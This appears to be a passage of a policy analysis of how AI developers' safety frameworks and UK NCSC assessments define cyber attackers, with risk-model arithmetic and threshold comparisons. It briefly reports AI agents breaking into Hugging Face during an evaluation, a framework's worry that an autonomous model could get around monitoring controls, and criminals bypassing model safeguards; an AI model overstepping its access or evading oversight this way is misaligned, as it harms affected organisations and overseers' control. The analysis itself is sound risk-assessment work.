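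Attackers who do not want a worldwide disaster can still lose control of an attack. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, but it spread through company networks to the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Russian companies. The formula above leaves out such cases because it includes only attempts meant to be catastrophic. A fuller version would add the chance that a restrained operation gets out of control. If this happened in 1 of every 10,000 restrained operations, the 50 teams in the example would accidentally cause about 0.01 severe attacks a year, or about 0.02 if AI doubled their output. The accidents alone would then be comparable to the novices' contribution.

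Attackers can lose control of their tools as well as their attacks. NotPetya and WannaCry both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed and that an unidentified group published in April 2017. Any restraint the agency showed in using the exploit did not limit how others used it. A state that used AI to build a self-spreading weapon could similarly lose control of it to people who could never have built it.

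Deterrence also works better on some states than on others. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so further ones would deter it less than they would deter a country with more trade to lose. Its hackers steal money for the state, a motive most intelligence services lack. In a war, deterrence could fail altogether, because the attacker would already be suffering the consequences meant to discourage it.

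A long period without catastrophic attacks is weak evidence about what states could do in a war. If each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a war in which 20 such attacks succeed, the average is still 0.2 attacks a year, but the chance of twenty years without any is 82 per cent. If AI had helped states hide in twice as many networks before the war, the victims could face 40 such attacks at once.

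Criminals have their own reason for restraint, because a gang that causes a national emergency attracts the attention of police and intelligence services that would otherwise ignore it. That did not stop DarkSide from causing one when it attacked Colonial Pipeline. Afterward, DarkSide announced that it wanted to make money, not to cause problems for society, and said it would vet its customers' targets in future.

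The best argument for worrying about novices despite their poor odds of success is that nobody can restrain them. A destructive state operation needs political approval and the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object, leak or delay. If a model could do the whole job, one person's decision would be enough. OpenAI makes a similar point in its framework, warning that exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning people or groups acting alone. The argument is sound, but it applies only to a model that can do nearly the whole job, including the steps that the 2026 tests left out.

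### One huge attack or many small ones

Counting only severe attacks leaves out harm that builds up from many lesser ones. If OpenAI's threshold applies to a year's total harm, ordinary cybercrime may already exceed it. Anterola and colleagues cite an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out costs that are hard to measure, such as stolen designs and damaged reputations.

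An expert quoted anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, made the same point about a lower threshold. The expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the survey's threshold for catastrophic economic damage. Many of these attacks would presumably have happened without AI, so the figure does not show how much of the damage AI has added.

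On a cumulative definition, extra cybercrime counts as a catastrophe once it costs $200 billion. If the central estimate is right, cybercrime would have to rise by 40 per cent to reach that threshold. It would have to rise by 20 per cent at the top of the range and triple at the bottom. Criminals commit most cybercrime, so they matter much more under this definition than states do. A model that made every gang 40 per cent more productive could be catastrophic without enabling any new kind of attack.

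The number of extra attacks would still have to be very large. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,300 per complaint. It would take about ten million more crimes of that size to cost $200 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's total as a lower bound because many victims never report.

There is a reasonable case for treating ten million thefts differently from one disaster, because most theft victims recover, and banks and software companies have time to respond before the total becomes catastrophic. OpenAI requires the risks it tracks to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm is felt at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it. A single attack on a power grid fits this much better than a year of fraud. Yet the risk OpenAI associates with its High level is a greater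 volume of existing attacks, which would normally build up over time.

One argument for counting small attacks is that their total damage may grow faster than their number. Suppose the specialists who restore hacked companies can handle 100 cases a week, each repair takes a week, and each company loses $1 million for every week it is out of action. If 90 companies need help each week, they lose $900 million over ten weeks. If 120 need help each week, a queue forms and reaches 200 companies by the end of the ten weeks. The average company hit during that time waits a week before its repair begins, so the total loss is $2.4 billion, more than two and a half times the damage from a third more attacks.

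Defenders would adapt to some extent, for instance by training more specialists, helping the most important victims first or using AI for repairs. But these measures take time, and if AI increased the number of attacks within weeks, a queue of victims waiting for help could form before the measures had much effect. A state or a gang could also create a queue on purpose by launching many small attacks just before a large one. Novices could contribute to this overload even if none of them could cause a disaster alone.

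### The SaferAI risk models

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, have made the most detailed public attempt to estimate AI's effect on each class of attacker. They defined nine types of attack, using RAND's levels for the attackers, and estimated the yearly damage from each without AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, their baseline is

10 gangs × 200 attempts per gang × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

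The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, from getting in to locking the files. The researchers compared the result with what known gangs earn to check whether it was plausible.

They then asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change each number. The questions took the form "If a model can solve this test problem, how many gangs would attempt this attack?" The problems came from two published tests, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. They gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. A computer simulation combined the answers many times to produce a range of possible losses.

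Getting fifty estimates from each expert for one type of attack took weeks or months. For the other eight types, the researchers had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. The table shows the direction of the estimated change in yearly damage when attackers have the best AI of October 2025.

| RAND level | Attack | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing emails, then altered invoices | Largest increase |
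| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Increase |
| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional power company | Increase |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large power company | Increase |
| OC5 | Spying on a weapons manufacturer | Decrease |

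Amateurs gained the most and the most capable states lost, but Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an attacker's level and the uplift. With AI good enough to solve all the test problems, estimated risk rose well above the October 2025 level. No single factor explained the growth across all nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of change, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police. This conflicts with the 2026 threat reports, in which speed and scale are the most common gains, possibly because the simulated experts had not seen those reports.

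The estimated decrease for top state spies is probably not real. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would cause friction and mislead their users, but they also thought top spies could limit these problems. Part of the decrease came from how the simulation handled rare, expensive outcomes. If an attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million the tenth time, its average cost is $10.9 million. An estimator who considers only the usual range will put the average near $1 million, even if they think AI makes the attack slightly worse. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

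The human experts and the simulated ones also disagreed on the one type of attack that both assessed. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were close, but the humans expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The ranking of attackers could still be right if the language model underestimated every type of attack equally, but nobody has tested whether it did.

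The models have other limits that matter for catastrophes. They measure only money, so they leave out deaths. They assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They also estimate average damage, whereas a severe-harm threshold concerns rare, extreme attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to judge, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

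The models also cannot be used to judge whether novices could cause a disaster, because the researchers excluded hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They illustrate the difficulty with the example of script kiddies attacking a uranium plant. The baseline for such attacks is zero, so there is nothing to multiply, and an estimator would have to invent the number of attackers and attempts. The case for worrying about novices rests mainly on uplift that takes a person from no chance of success to a small chance, which is the kind this method handles worst.

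### Newer estimates

Anterola and colleagues built on this work in July 2026. They divide attackers into five tiers adapted from RAND's levels, from low-skilled people who attack in great numbers to state teams. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks, raises the chance of success for the three lower tiers, and doesn't change the damage per successful attack.

They conclude that making a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview publicly available through an ordinary online service could cause far more than $1 billion of extra damage a year. They calculate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what such a release would allow to keep the extra damage below $1 billion. This implies that an unrestricted service would cause about $67 billion of extra damage a year.

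The authors chose the inputs themselves and call them illustrative, so the $67 billion is closer to a worked example than a forecast. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year rather than $500 billion, the total falls to about $13 billion, still well above $1 billion. But the assumptions partly determine which attackers matter. The authors assumed a higher chance of success for the lower tiers, and they fixed the damage per success, so the model cannot include an attacker who moves from a small victim to a large one. The total also covers a year and many attacks, so it cannot be compared directly with a law or policy about a single disaster.

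*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update when new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues also use them. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the technique on phishing, one of the easier subjects because it is common and well documented. Researchers have much less evidence about attacks that have never happened.

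As of September 2026, researchers had not agreed on a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a specialist workshop, lists the SaferAI models among the current proposals. It also describes a review that attributes slow progress to fragmented practice, in which capability tests, safety arguments and partial estimates do not fit together. A developer still has to rely largely on its own judgement about whether novices or states are more likely to cause $200 billion of damage with its next model.

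## The attacker in AI developers' safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report collected cyber thresholds from six AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker in theirs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe what a model can do, how well defended its target is or how much harm could follow, without specifying who the attacker is.

### The wording in January 2026

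The table summarizes the thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The Forum published only those on which it saw consensus, so a developer may have other thresholds.

| Developer and level | Attacker | Gain that counts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Material uplift, beyond other public tools, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Not stated |
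| Anthropic (2025 policy) | None | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | None | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | None | Automated break-in from start to finish | Company-sized network with best-practice protection |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them | Popular software with good security |
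| Meta, Cyber 3 | None | Widespread economic damage from long-running scams at scale | People and companies |
| Microsoft, Medium | Low-skilled | Partly automated phishing and similar low-level deception | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled | Meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled | Meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities | Not stated |
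| Microsoft, Critical (alternative) | Well-resourced expert | New and effective attack strategies | Hardened |
| OpenAI, High | None | Removing bottlenecks to scaling operations, including by automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Working zero-day exploits of every severity without human help, or new strategies carried out from a high-level goal | Many hardened, critical real-world systems |

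Amazon's threshold covers one kind of person and one kind of attack. A model that could help a student this much could probably help some beginners as much. But a model that helped only people with ten years' experience find valuable flaws would not meet the threshold, however many flaws they found.

Microsoft tries to rank attackers and attacks on a single scale. At its High level, a low-to-medium skilled attacker might use the model to discover a new chain of zero-day exploits. At its Critical level, a low-skilled attacker finds and exploits "major vulnerabilities", which sounds no harder. The main difference seems to be the attacker's lower starting skill. Microsoft also places a well-resourced expert at Critical if the model helps the expert devise something new against a hardened target. None of the other five developers names a highly skilled attacker.

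Meta defines its levels by outcomes rather than abilities, and its definitions are the most specific about the target. Cyber 1 requires a network that is, for example, fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. Even so, if a Meta model matched GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, Meta would have to decide whether it had reached Cyber 1, because nobody responded to the security software's alerts in that test. For Cyber 3, which involves no hacking, Meta counts the combined cost of many scams. No other developer in the table has a separate threshold for harm that accumulates from small crimes.

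Anthropic's entry has a weaker formal status than the others. The 2025 policy put cyber operations on a list of abilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It reserved automatic safeguards for other abilities, chiefly help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. The Forum nevertheless lists the entry as a capability threshold. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Since December 2025, its separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has included cyber offence among the risks it assesses.

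### Two models against six policies

The wording changes which models a developer must restrict. For example, the hypothetical model that guided a nineteen-year-old through hacking an accounting firm can exploit published flaws but not find new ones. A second hypothetical model makes expert teams five times as productive with their usual methods but cannot finish an attack without the experts.

| Developer | Model that guides a novice into unpatched servers | Model that makes experts five times as productive |
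|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Below the threshold, since it finds nothing new | Below the threshold, since it finds nothing new and helps only experts |
| Anthropic (2025) | Probably below, since the attack is not sophisticated | Probably reaches it, if the attacks are destructive |
| Google DeepMind | Reaches it only if many small break-ins add up to severe harm | Reaches it if the extra operations add enough expected harm |
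| Meta | Below, since the target is poorly protected | Below, since people still do part of the work |
| Microsoft | Arguably Critical, if the published flaw counts as major | Below, since the methods are not new |
| OpenAI | Unclear; depends on whether a known flaw on a neglected server is "operationally relevant" | High if faster experts count as a removed bottleneck; below if High requires automation |

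These classifications are interpretations of short definitions, and the developers might classify either model differently. Microsoft presumably does not want its highest level to include a model that helps a teenager exploit old flaws, but its wording permits that. The second model is the harder case for most of the six developers. Under Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's wording, it could help a criminal gang go from five victims a month to twenty-five without reaching any threshold in the table. Anthropic's threshold covers destructive attacks, so it would not apply if the gang only stole data.

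### How much the developers agree

The Forum reports an "emerging consensus" around two thresholds. One is non-expert uplift, where a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is autonomous attack, where a system carries out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum adds that almost all current thresholds focus on models closing the gap in expertise between untrained people and specialists.

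The wording it collects only partly supports this. Amazon and Microsoft mention people below expert level, and the other four developers do not. Meta and OpenAI refer to automating an attack from end to end, and Anthropic refers to automating sophisticated attacks, which is close to that. Amazon refers to automating one part of an attack, the development and use of exploits. Microsoft mentions automation only for separate low-level tasks, and DeepMind does not mention it. No developer in the table clearly has both of the Forum's thresholds.

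A model that can attack autonomously also gives non-experts uplift, because anybody who can type a goal can use it. But a model that coached beginners through each step would also give them a great deal of uplift without automating anything, and a threshold for autonomous attack would miss it. The Forum wrote its report after discussions among its members, so it may also reflect shared views that the published policies leave out.

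The developers agree much more about zero-days. Five of the six, all but DeepMind, refer to finding new vulnerabilities or exploits, and the Forum is right that nearly all of the developers treat this as a marker of danger. Most developers are therefore concerned about the same difficult task, but they don't agree on who would use the model to do it.

The Forum's admission that frameworks generally leave out APTs is more accurate, though Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. That level would cover a state team that used a model to invent a new way into hardened networks, but probably not GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude run standard tools. However, a developer that names no attacker has not excluded APTs. Anthropic's phrase "significantly enhance" fits APTs well, since a model can enhance only an ability that somebody already has, and DeepMind's expected harm includes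 any harm that state groups would add.

Developers may also name attackers in documents that outsiders cannot read. The Forum advises its members to build threat scenarios that specify the attacker and their skill level, "from novices to advanced persistent threat groups", along with the flaw, the techniques and the likely impact. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves such threat models before they shape the thresholds. If only the threat model names the attacker, a team inside the company knows what it is guarding against, but outsiders cannot check whether a particular rating followed from that model.

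Nor do the tests reveal the attacker. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite for cyber risk, all of which test the model without a human user. The Forum does describe controlled trials with human participants as a separate method. It also recommends checking whether a model does five difficult things significantly better than other available resources can:

- help to plan an attack
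- find or help to find a new zero-day exploit
- develop complex malware
- gain greater privileges inside a system
- attack a hardened target alone

A developer could run all five checks and still not know whether a beginner could have got the same results out of the model.

### DeepMind and the amateur

Google DeepMind initially named an attacker. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had two cyber levels. One covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. The other covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. These levels fit the Forum's consensus better than DeepMind's entry in the Forum's table does.

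Version 2, from February 2025, defined the uplift level by the cost of attacks and no longer referred to an amateur. A model reached the level if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and so cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten. Rodriguez and colleagues developed this approach in their DeepMind paper on the cost of each stage of an attack.

A tenfold cost reduction is a demanding standard. Given that paper's average cost shares, an AI that did the four most expensive stages for free would make an attack only about 5.6 times cheaper. To exceed a tenfold reduction, it would also have to do a fifth stage for free, leaving only the installation and command-and-control stages to people.

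A cost standard also suits professional attackers better than amateurs, because a professional's attack already has a cost that a model can reduce. An amateur who could not disrupt a power grid at any price has no starting cost from which to measure a tenfold reduction, unless the evaluator uses the price of hiring a team to do it. DeepMind would have had to use that price to apply its second version to the attacker it had named in its first.

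Version 3, from September 2025, contains the wording in the table, which requires uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. In principle this is the most complete of the three versions, because expected harm adds up over every class of attacker. It would count a slight improvement in many state teams as well as a dramatic one in a few amateurs. It is also the hardest to apply, because DeepMind would need to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they attack, and Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most about those numbers. The first version could at least have been tested by giving amateurs a model and a simulated power station.

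### OpenAI's lost measure of professional speed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four cyber levels, and the second, Medium, was about professionals. A model reached Medium if it made operators more productive by some margin on important tasks, for example by more than halving the time they took. These tasks included turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network towards a goal, picking out valuable information and staying undetected.

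OpenAI explained that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill, which people generally learn from experience, so a model that could replace or speed up a professional would improve "the quality or quantity of attacks". It added that the measure, which defines and quantifies throughput uplift, also covered low-level and possibly state-backed attackers who use known methods, and gave the example of Russian disinformation groups that buy their tools.

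The number applied to individual tasks, so the gain for a whole operation could be smaller. If a model doubled an operator's speed on tasks that made up 60 per cent of the work, the operation would go about 1.4 times as fast. An evaluator could still have tested the claim by timing professionals with and without the model.

The 2025 framework has no Medium level. The other two changed as well.

| Level | 2023 | 2025 |
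|---|---|---|
| Medium | Professionals more productive by a set margin, such as more than twofold | No such level |
| High | Proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or whole operations from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
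| Critical | Working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", or new strategies from a high-level goal | Working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies from a high-level goal |

Dropping the Medium level did not by itself loosen any rule about releases, because the 2023 text already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. But Medium was the only published cyber level at which OpenAI measured how much a model helped working attackers. If a company stops measuring this, it will find it harder to know when the help has become dangerous.

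The new Critical level is easier to reach in one respect. An evaluator could hardly show that a model can break all software, but a long list of successful exploits could show that it can break "many" hardened systems. The other route to Critical, in which a model carries out new strategies when given a high-level goal, barely changed.

In 2023 OpenAI also explained whom each part of High would help. High-value exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything, would be "usable by actors of many skill levels". Automating whole operations would speed up professional attacks. The briefer 2025 text links High to a greater volume of existing attacks. Those come mostly from people who can already attack. At Critical, the user supplies little more than a goal and could be almost anyone. This implies that the 2025 levels start with established attackers at High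 and add novices at Critical.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, does name a beneficiary. The definition of its middle cyber tier, Tier 2, closely follows the High level but covers substantial uplift to "small organizations". OpenAI does not define the term. It could describe a ransomware gang of ten experienced people, which would be OC3 on RAND's scale, or a handful of activists with little training. It doesn't naturally describe a lone novice or a large intelligence agency.

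Tier 1, the lowest, is more revealing about skilled attackers. It includes material technical help to active operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice on operational security that prolongs a campaign. A professional gang would value both, and OpenAI puts them in the same tier as questions about publicly documented exploits.

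### Novices in the biology thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 framework is much more explicit about biological and chemical weapons than about cyber. A model is High in the biological and chemical field if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create known threats. The help must be meaningful relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The cyber definition of High specifies a result but no attacker or baseline.

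OpenAI's novice has some basic training. In its 2023 framework, the equivalent person had taken something like an introductory university biology course. That framework sorted biological risk by how much expertise the user needed: Medium if the model helped existing experts, High if it helped anyone with basic training, and Critical if it helped anyone at all. The cyber levels instead rose with the model's independence, from speeding up an operator to working alone.

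The biology thresholds also cover experts. OpenAI's current Critical level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst known pathogens. Microsoft's Critical level for cyber similarly includes both a low-skilled attacker and an expert, but OpenAI did not use this structure for cyber.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework also ties its chemical and biological threshold to uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors but specifies no actor for its cyber threshold.

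A hypothetical cyber threshold modeled on the biology ones might cover any model that, compared with the tools of 2021, gives anyone with a basic technical background meaningful help in carrying out known kinds of attack. Models may have met that threshold by early 2026. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges from plain instructions, and the attacker in Addis Ababa used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. The main dispute would be over the baseline, because criminals were already selling attack kits and hiring out their help in 2021.

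The hypothetical threshold would also cover far too much if its purpose is to prevent severe harm. A known pathogen can kill thousands of people, whereas a known way into an unpatched server usually costs one company some money. This explains part of the difference, but OpenAI could still have named novices and required a severe result.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the contrast in its tiers, with novices in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons and small organisations in the middle tier for cyber. Minor help to experts belongs to the lowest tier in both fields. That tier includes a model that provides "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in biology, and help with familiar methods in an active hacking campaign.

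### Help that falls short of automation

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called the revised High cyber threshold vague and objected that it requires "automating". He argued that AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it can automate their work, and that this would be frightening in itself. He also thought the Critical threshold was extremely high.

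The effect of partial automation supports his view. If AI did four-fifths of the work, a gang could more than triple its output, yet a test that counts only attacks completed without human help might record no successes.

OpenAI can reply that automation is only an example. Under its definition, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and automation comes after the word "including". If a shortage of expert labour is a bottleneck, a model that more than triples each expert's output removes much of it. The definition is hard to parse, though, because its second half, about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, also requires automation.

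OpenAI's later post *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, favours the broader reading. It explained that a model would be High if it could produce working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or if it could "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". The second condition requires only assistance, and the people who run such intrusions are mostly professionals and states. On this reading, High would have covered a model that gave a group like GTG-1002 the help it got from Claude.

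The post explains the framework without amending it, so it does not settle the matter. The governance framework, which appeared months later, went back to automation and assigned help with known methods to Tier 1. A professional gang that tripled its output with such methods could therefore fall under Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on whether the evaluator considers how familiar the methods are or how much the output has grown.

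OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A further problem is that these scores do not measure how much faster a professional could have worked with GPT-5 in August, when it still failed nearly three-quarters of the exercise.

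Stein-Perlman himself thought the stakes fairly low for models available only through the developer's own service. People would probably misuse such a model on a small scale first, and the developer would notice and could withdraw it. The GTG-1002 case partly supports this, since Anthropic noticed the group and banned its accounts, but only after several break-ins. The argument fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back, and it is weaker for a patient state group, whose first visible act may be a large one.

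### From High to Critical

OpenAI began applying its cyber levels before it was sure any model had reached them. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and described the rating as a precaution.

Under the governance framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule it out, even without direct evidence. Some of its tests can show that a model falls short of a level, but a strong result on them does not prove that the model has reached it. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain tests, but it means that a High rating does not show that any particular group of attackers has become more dangerous.

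OpenAI applied the same rule when it issued the first Critical warning. It had rated several earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company wrote that tests of Astra over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The post repeats the two-part definition of Critical and does not discuss who might use the model.

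OpenAI's response addressed the model's own behaviour as much as misuse. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and began automatically monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky action. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. This was narrower than the halt to development that the framework prescribes at the Critical level. OpenAI did not formally rate the model Critical until 1 September, when it also described the safeguards.

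The rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November, came with more evidence about what the model can do. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to NDTV, 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown.

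These results are directly relevant to the first part of the Critical definition, which requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. A Firefox engineer described the browser as one of the world's most hardened and closely examined pieces of software at the start of 2026. It is less clear from the published account whether the model met the condition "without human intervention", since researchers used the model and sometimes combined it with other models.

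On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent. The first is rated Critical and the second High, but the framework does not specify a passing score on this or any other test. OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much help from researchers is too much.

The security company Dragos ran a test with less human guidance. It put a frontier model on a simulated power plant and "told it almost nothing", according to its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee. The model distinguished the plant's industrial equipment from its ordinary office systems, then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty parts of a power network. Lee's account suggests that a user could get this far without knowing much about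 power stations. It does not show that a novice could cause a blackout, because the test took place in a controlled laboratory and Lee describes finding flaws, not damaging a plant.

None of the published evidence compares what different people could do with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's definition does not require such a comparison, and the company has separately decided whom to trust with the model by approving customers.

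Because the wording names no attacker, it has the advantage of also covering attacks that no person ordered. The 2025 framework warns that a model with High cyber abilities that could also act independently for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring controls. A threshold limited to low-skilled criminals would miss that danger. OpenAI faced a version of it in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. Astra was not involved.

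After that incident, OpenAI set out to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold and said that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20 per cent extra computing. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised version. When it released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it still used the Critical level of its existing framework, which does not mention an attacker.

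## The attacker in government definitions, and why the answers differ

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sorted attackers into three classes and estimated how much AI would help each class at each stage of an attack over the next two years.

### The NCSC's three classes

The grades below come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Social engineering means tricking people, for example with phishing emails. Lateral movement means moving from one computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration means copying data out of the network.

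| Stage | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Phishing, other social engineering and password theft | Significant (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Moderate (from low base) | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
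| Lateral movement | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale rises from "minimal" to "moderate" to "uplift" to "significant", so "uplift" with no adjective is higher than "moderate". On the British government's standard probability scale, a "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent.

The least skilled class gains most according to the grades, with the highest grade for reconnaissance and phishing and the same grade as everyone else for exfiltration. Yet the NCSC concluded that highly capable states were "best placed to harness AI's potential in advanced cyber operations". These findings are compatible because each grade measures a change from that class's own starting point. As the note "from low base" indicates, a large improvement may still leave a novice far behind a state team.

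Lateral movement is the only stage at which the NCSC expected AI to give novices no help. It is also the step that takes an attacker from one employee's stolen password to control of a company. The NCSC therefore expected novices to compromise more devices and accounts, but did not say whether they would cause larger disasters. The FortiGate attacker of early 2026 fits this forecast fairly well, since he got into hundreds of devices and gave up on the better-protected networks behind them.

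The grades for tools are harder to interpret. The NCSC graded uplift as moderate for novices and only minimal for organised crime groups, but elsewhere in the same assessment it wrote that uplift in writing malware and exploits would "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". The most likely explanation is that novices would buy the tools, since the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. If so, part of the novices' uplift depends on skilled criminals having gained first, and a definition that considers only one of the two groups would miss this dependence.

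The NCSC also graded intent, which most developers leave out of their thresholds. It rated intent high for the two stronger classes and "opportunistic" for the weakest. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI before 2026 and treated good training data as the main constraint. In its assessment, AI could write malware that evaded security filters only if trained on high-quality exploits, and the NCSC thought some states might have enough of them.

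### The later assessments

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, ranks attackers more bluntly, without a table. The NCSC judged that in the near term "only highly capable state actors" with enough money, training data and expertise would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Novices would gain "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic snooping and disruption, after skilled criminals had bypassed the models' safeguards and sold the result as a service.

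The NCSC expected the most important change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It expected attackers who could adapt models or build their own to find more zero-days, and attackers in general to exploit known flaws faster. The time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks had already shrunk to days. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

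Parts of the NCSC's assessment look too cautious after the events of 2025 and 2026. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that ran its espionage through Claude, did not need its own model or training data. GTG-10007, which used AI agents to hunt for zero-days, included two undergraduates. Models took over AISI's Zero Energy network without a skilled person guiding them, although nobody was defending it. But the NCSC's claim concerned the full potential of AI, and outsiders cannot see what a state does with a model on its own computers. The NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

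In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a separate report on AI-enabled threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports two of its forecasts for 2028, that states including Russia and China will routinely use AI in their cyber operations and that financially motivated criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC also warned of repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure, probably by hostile states.

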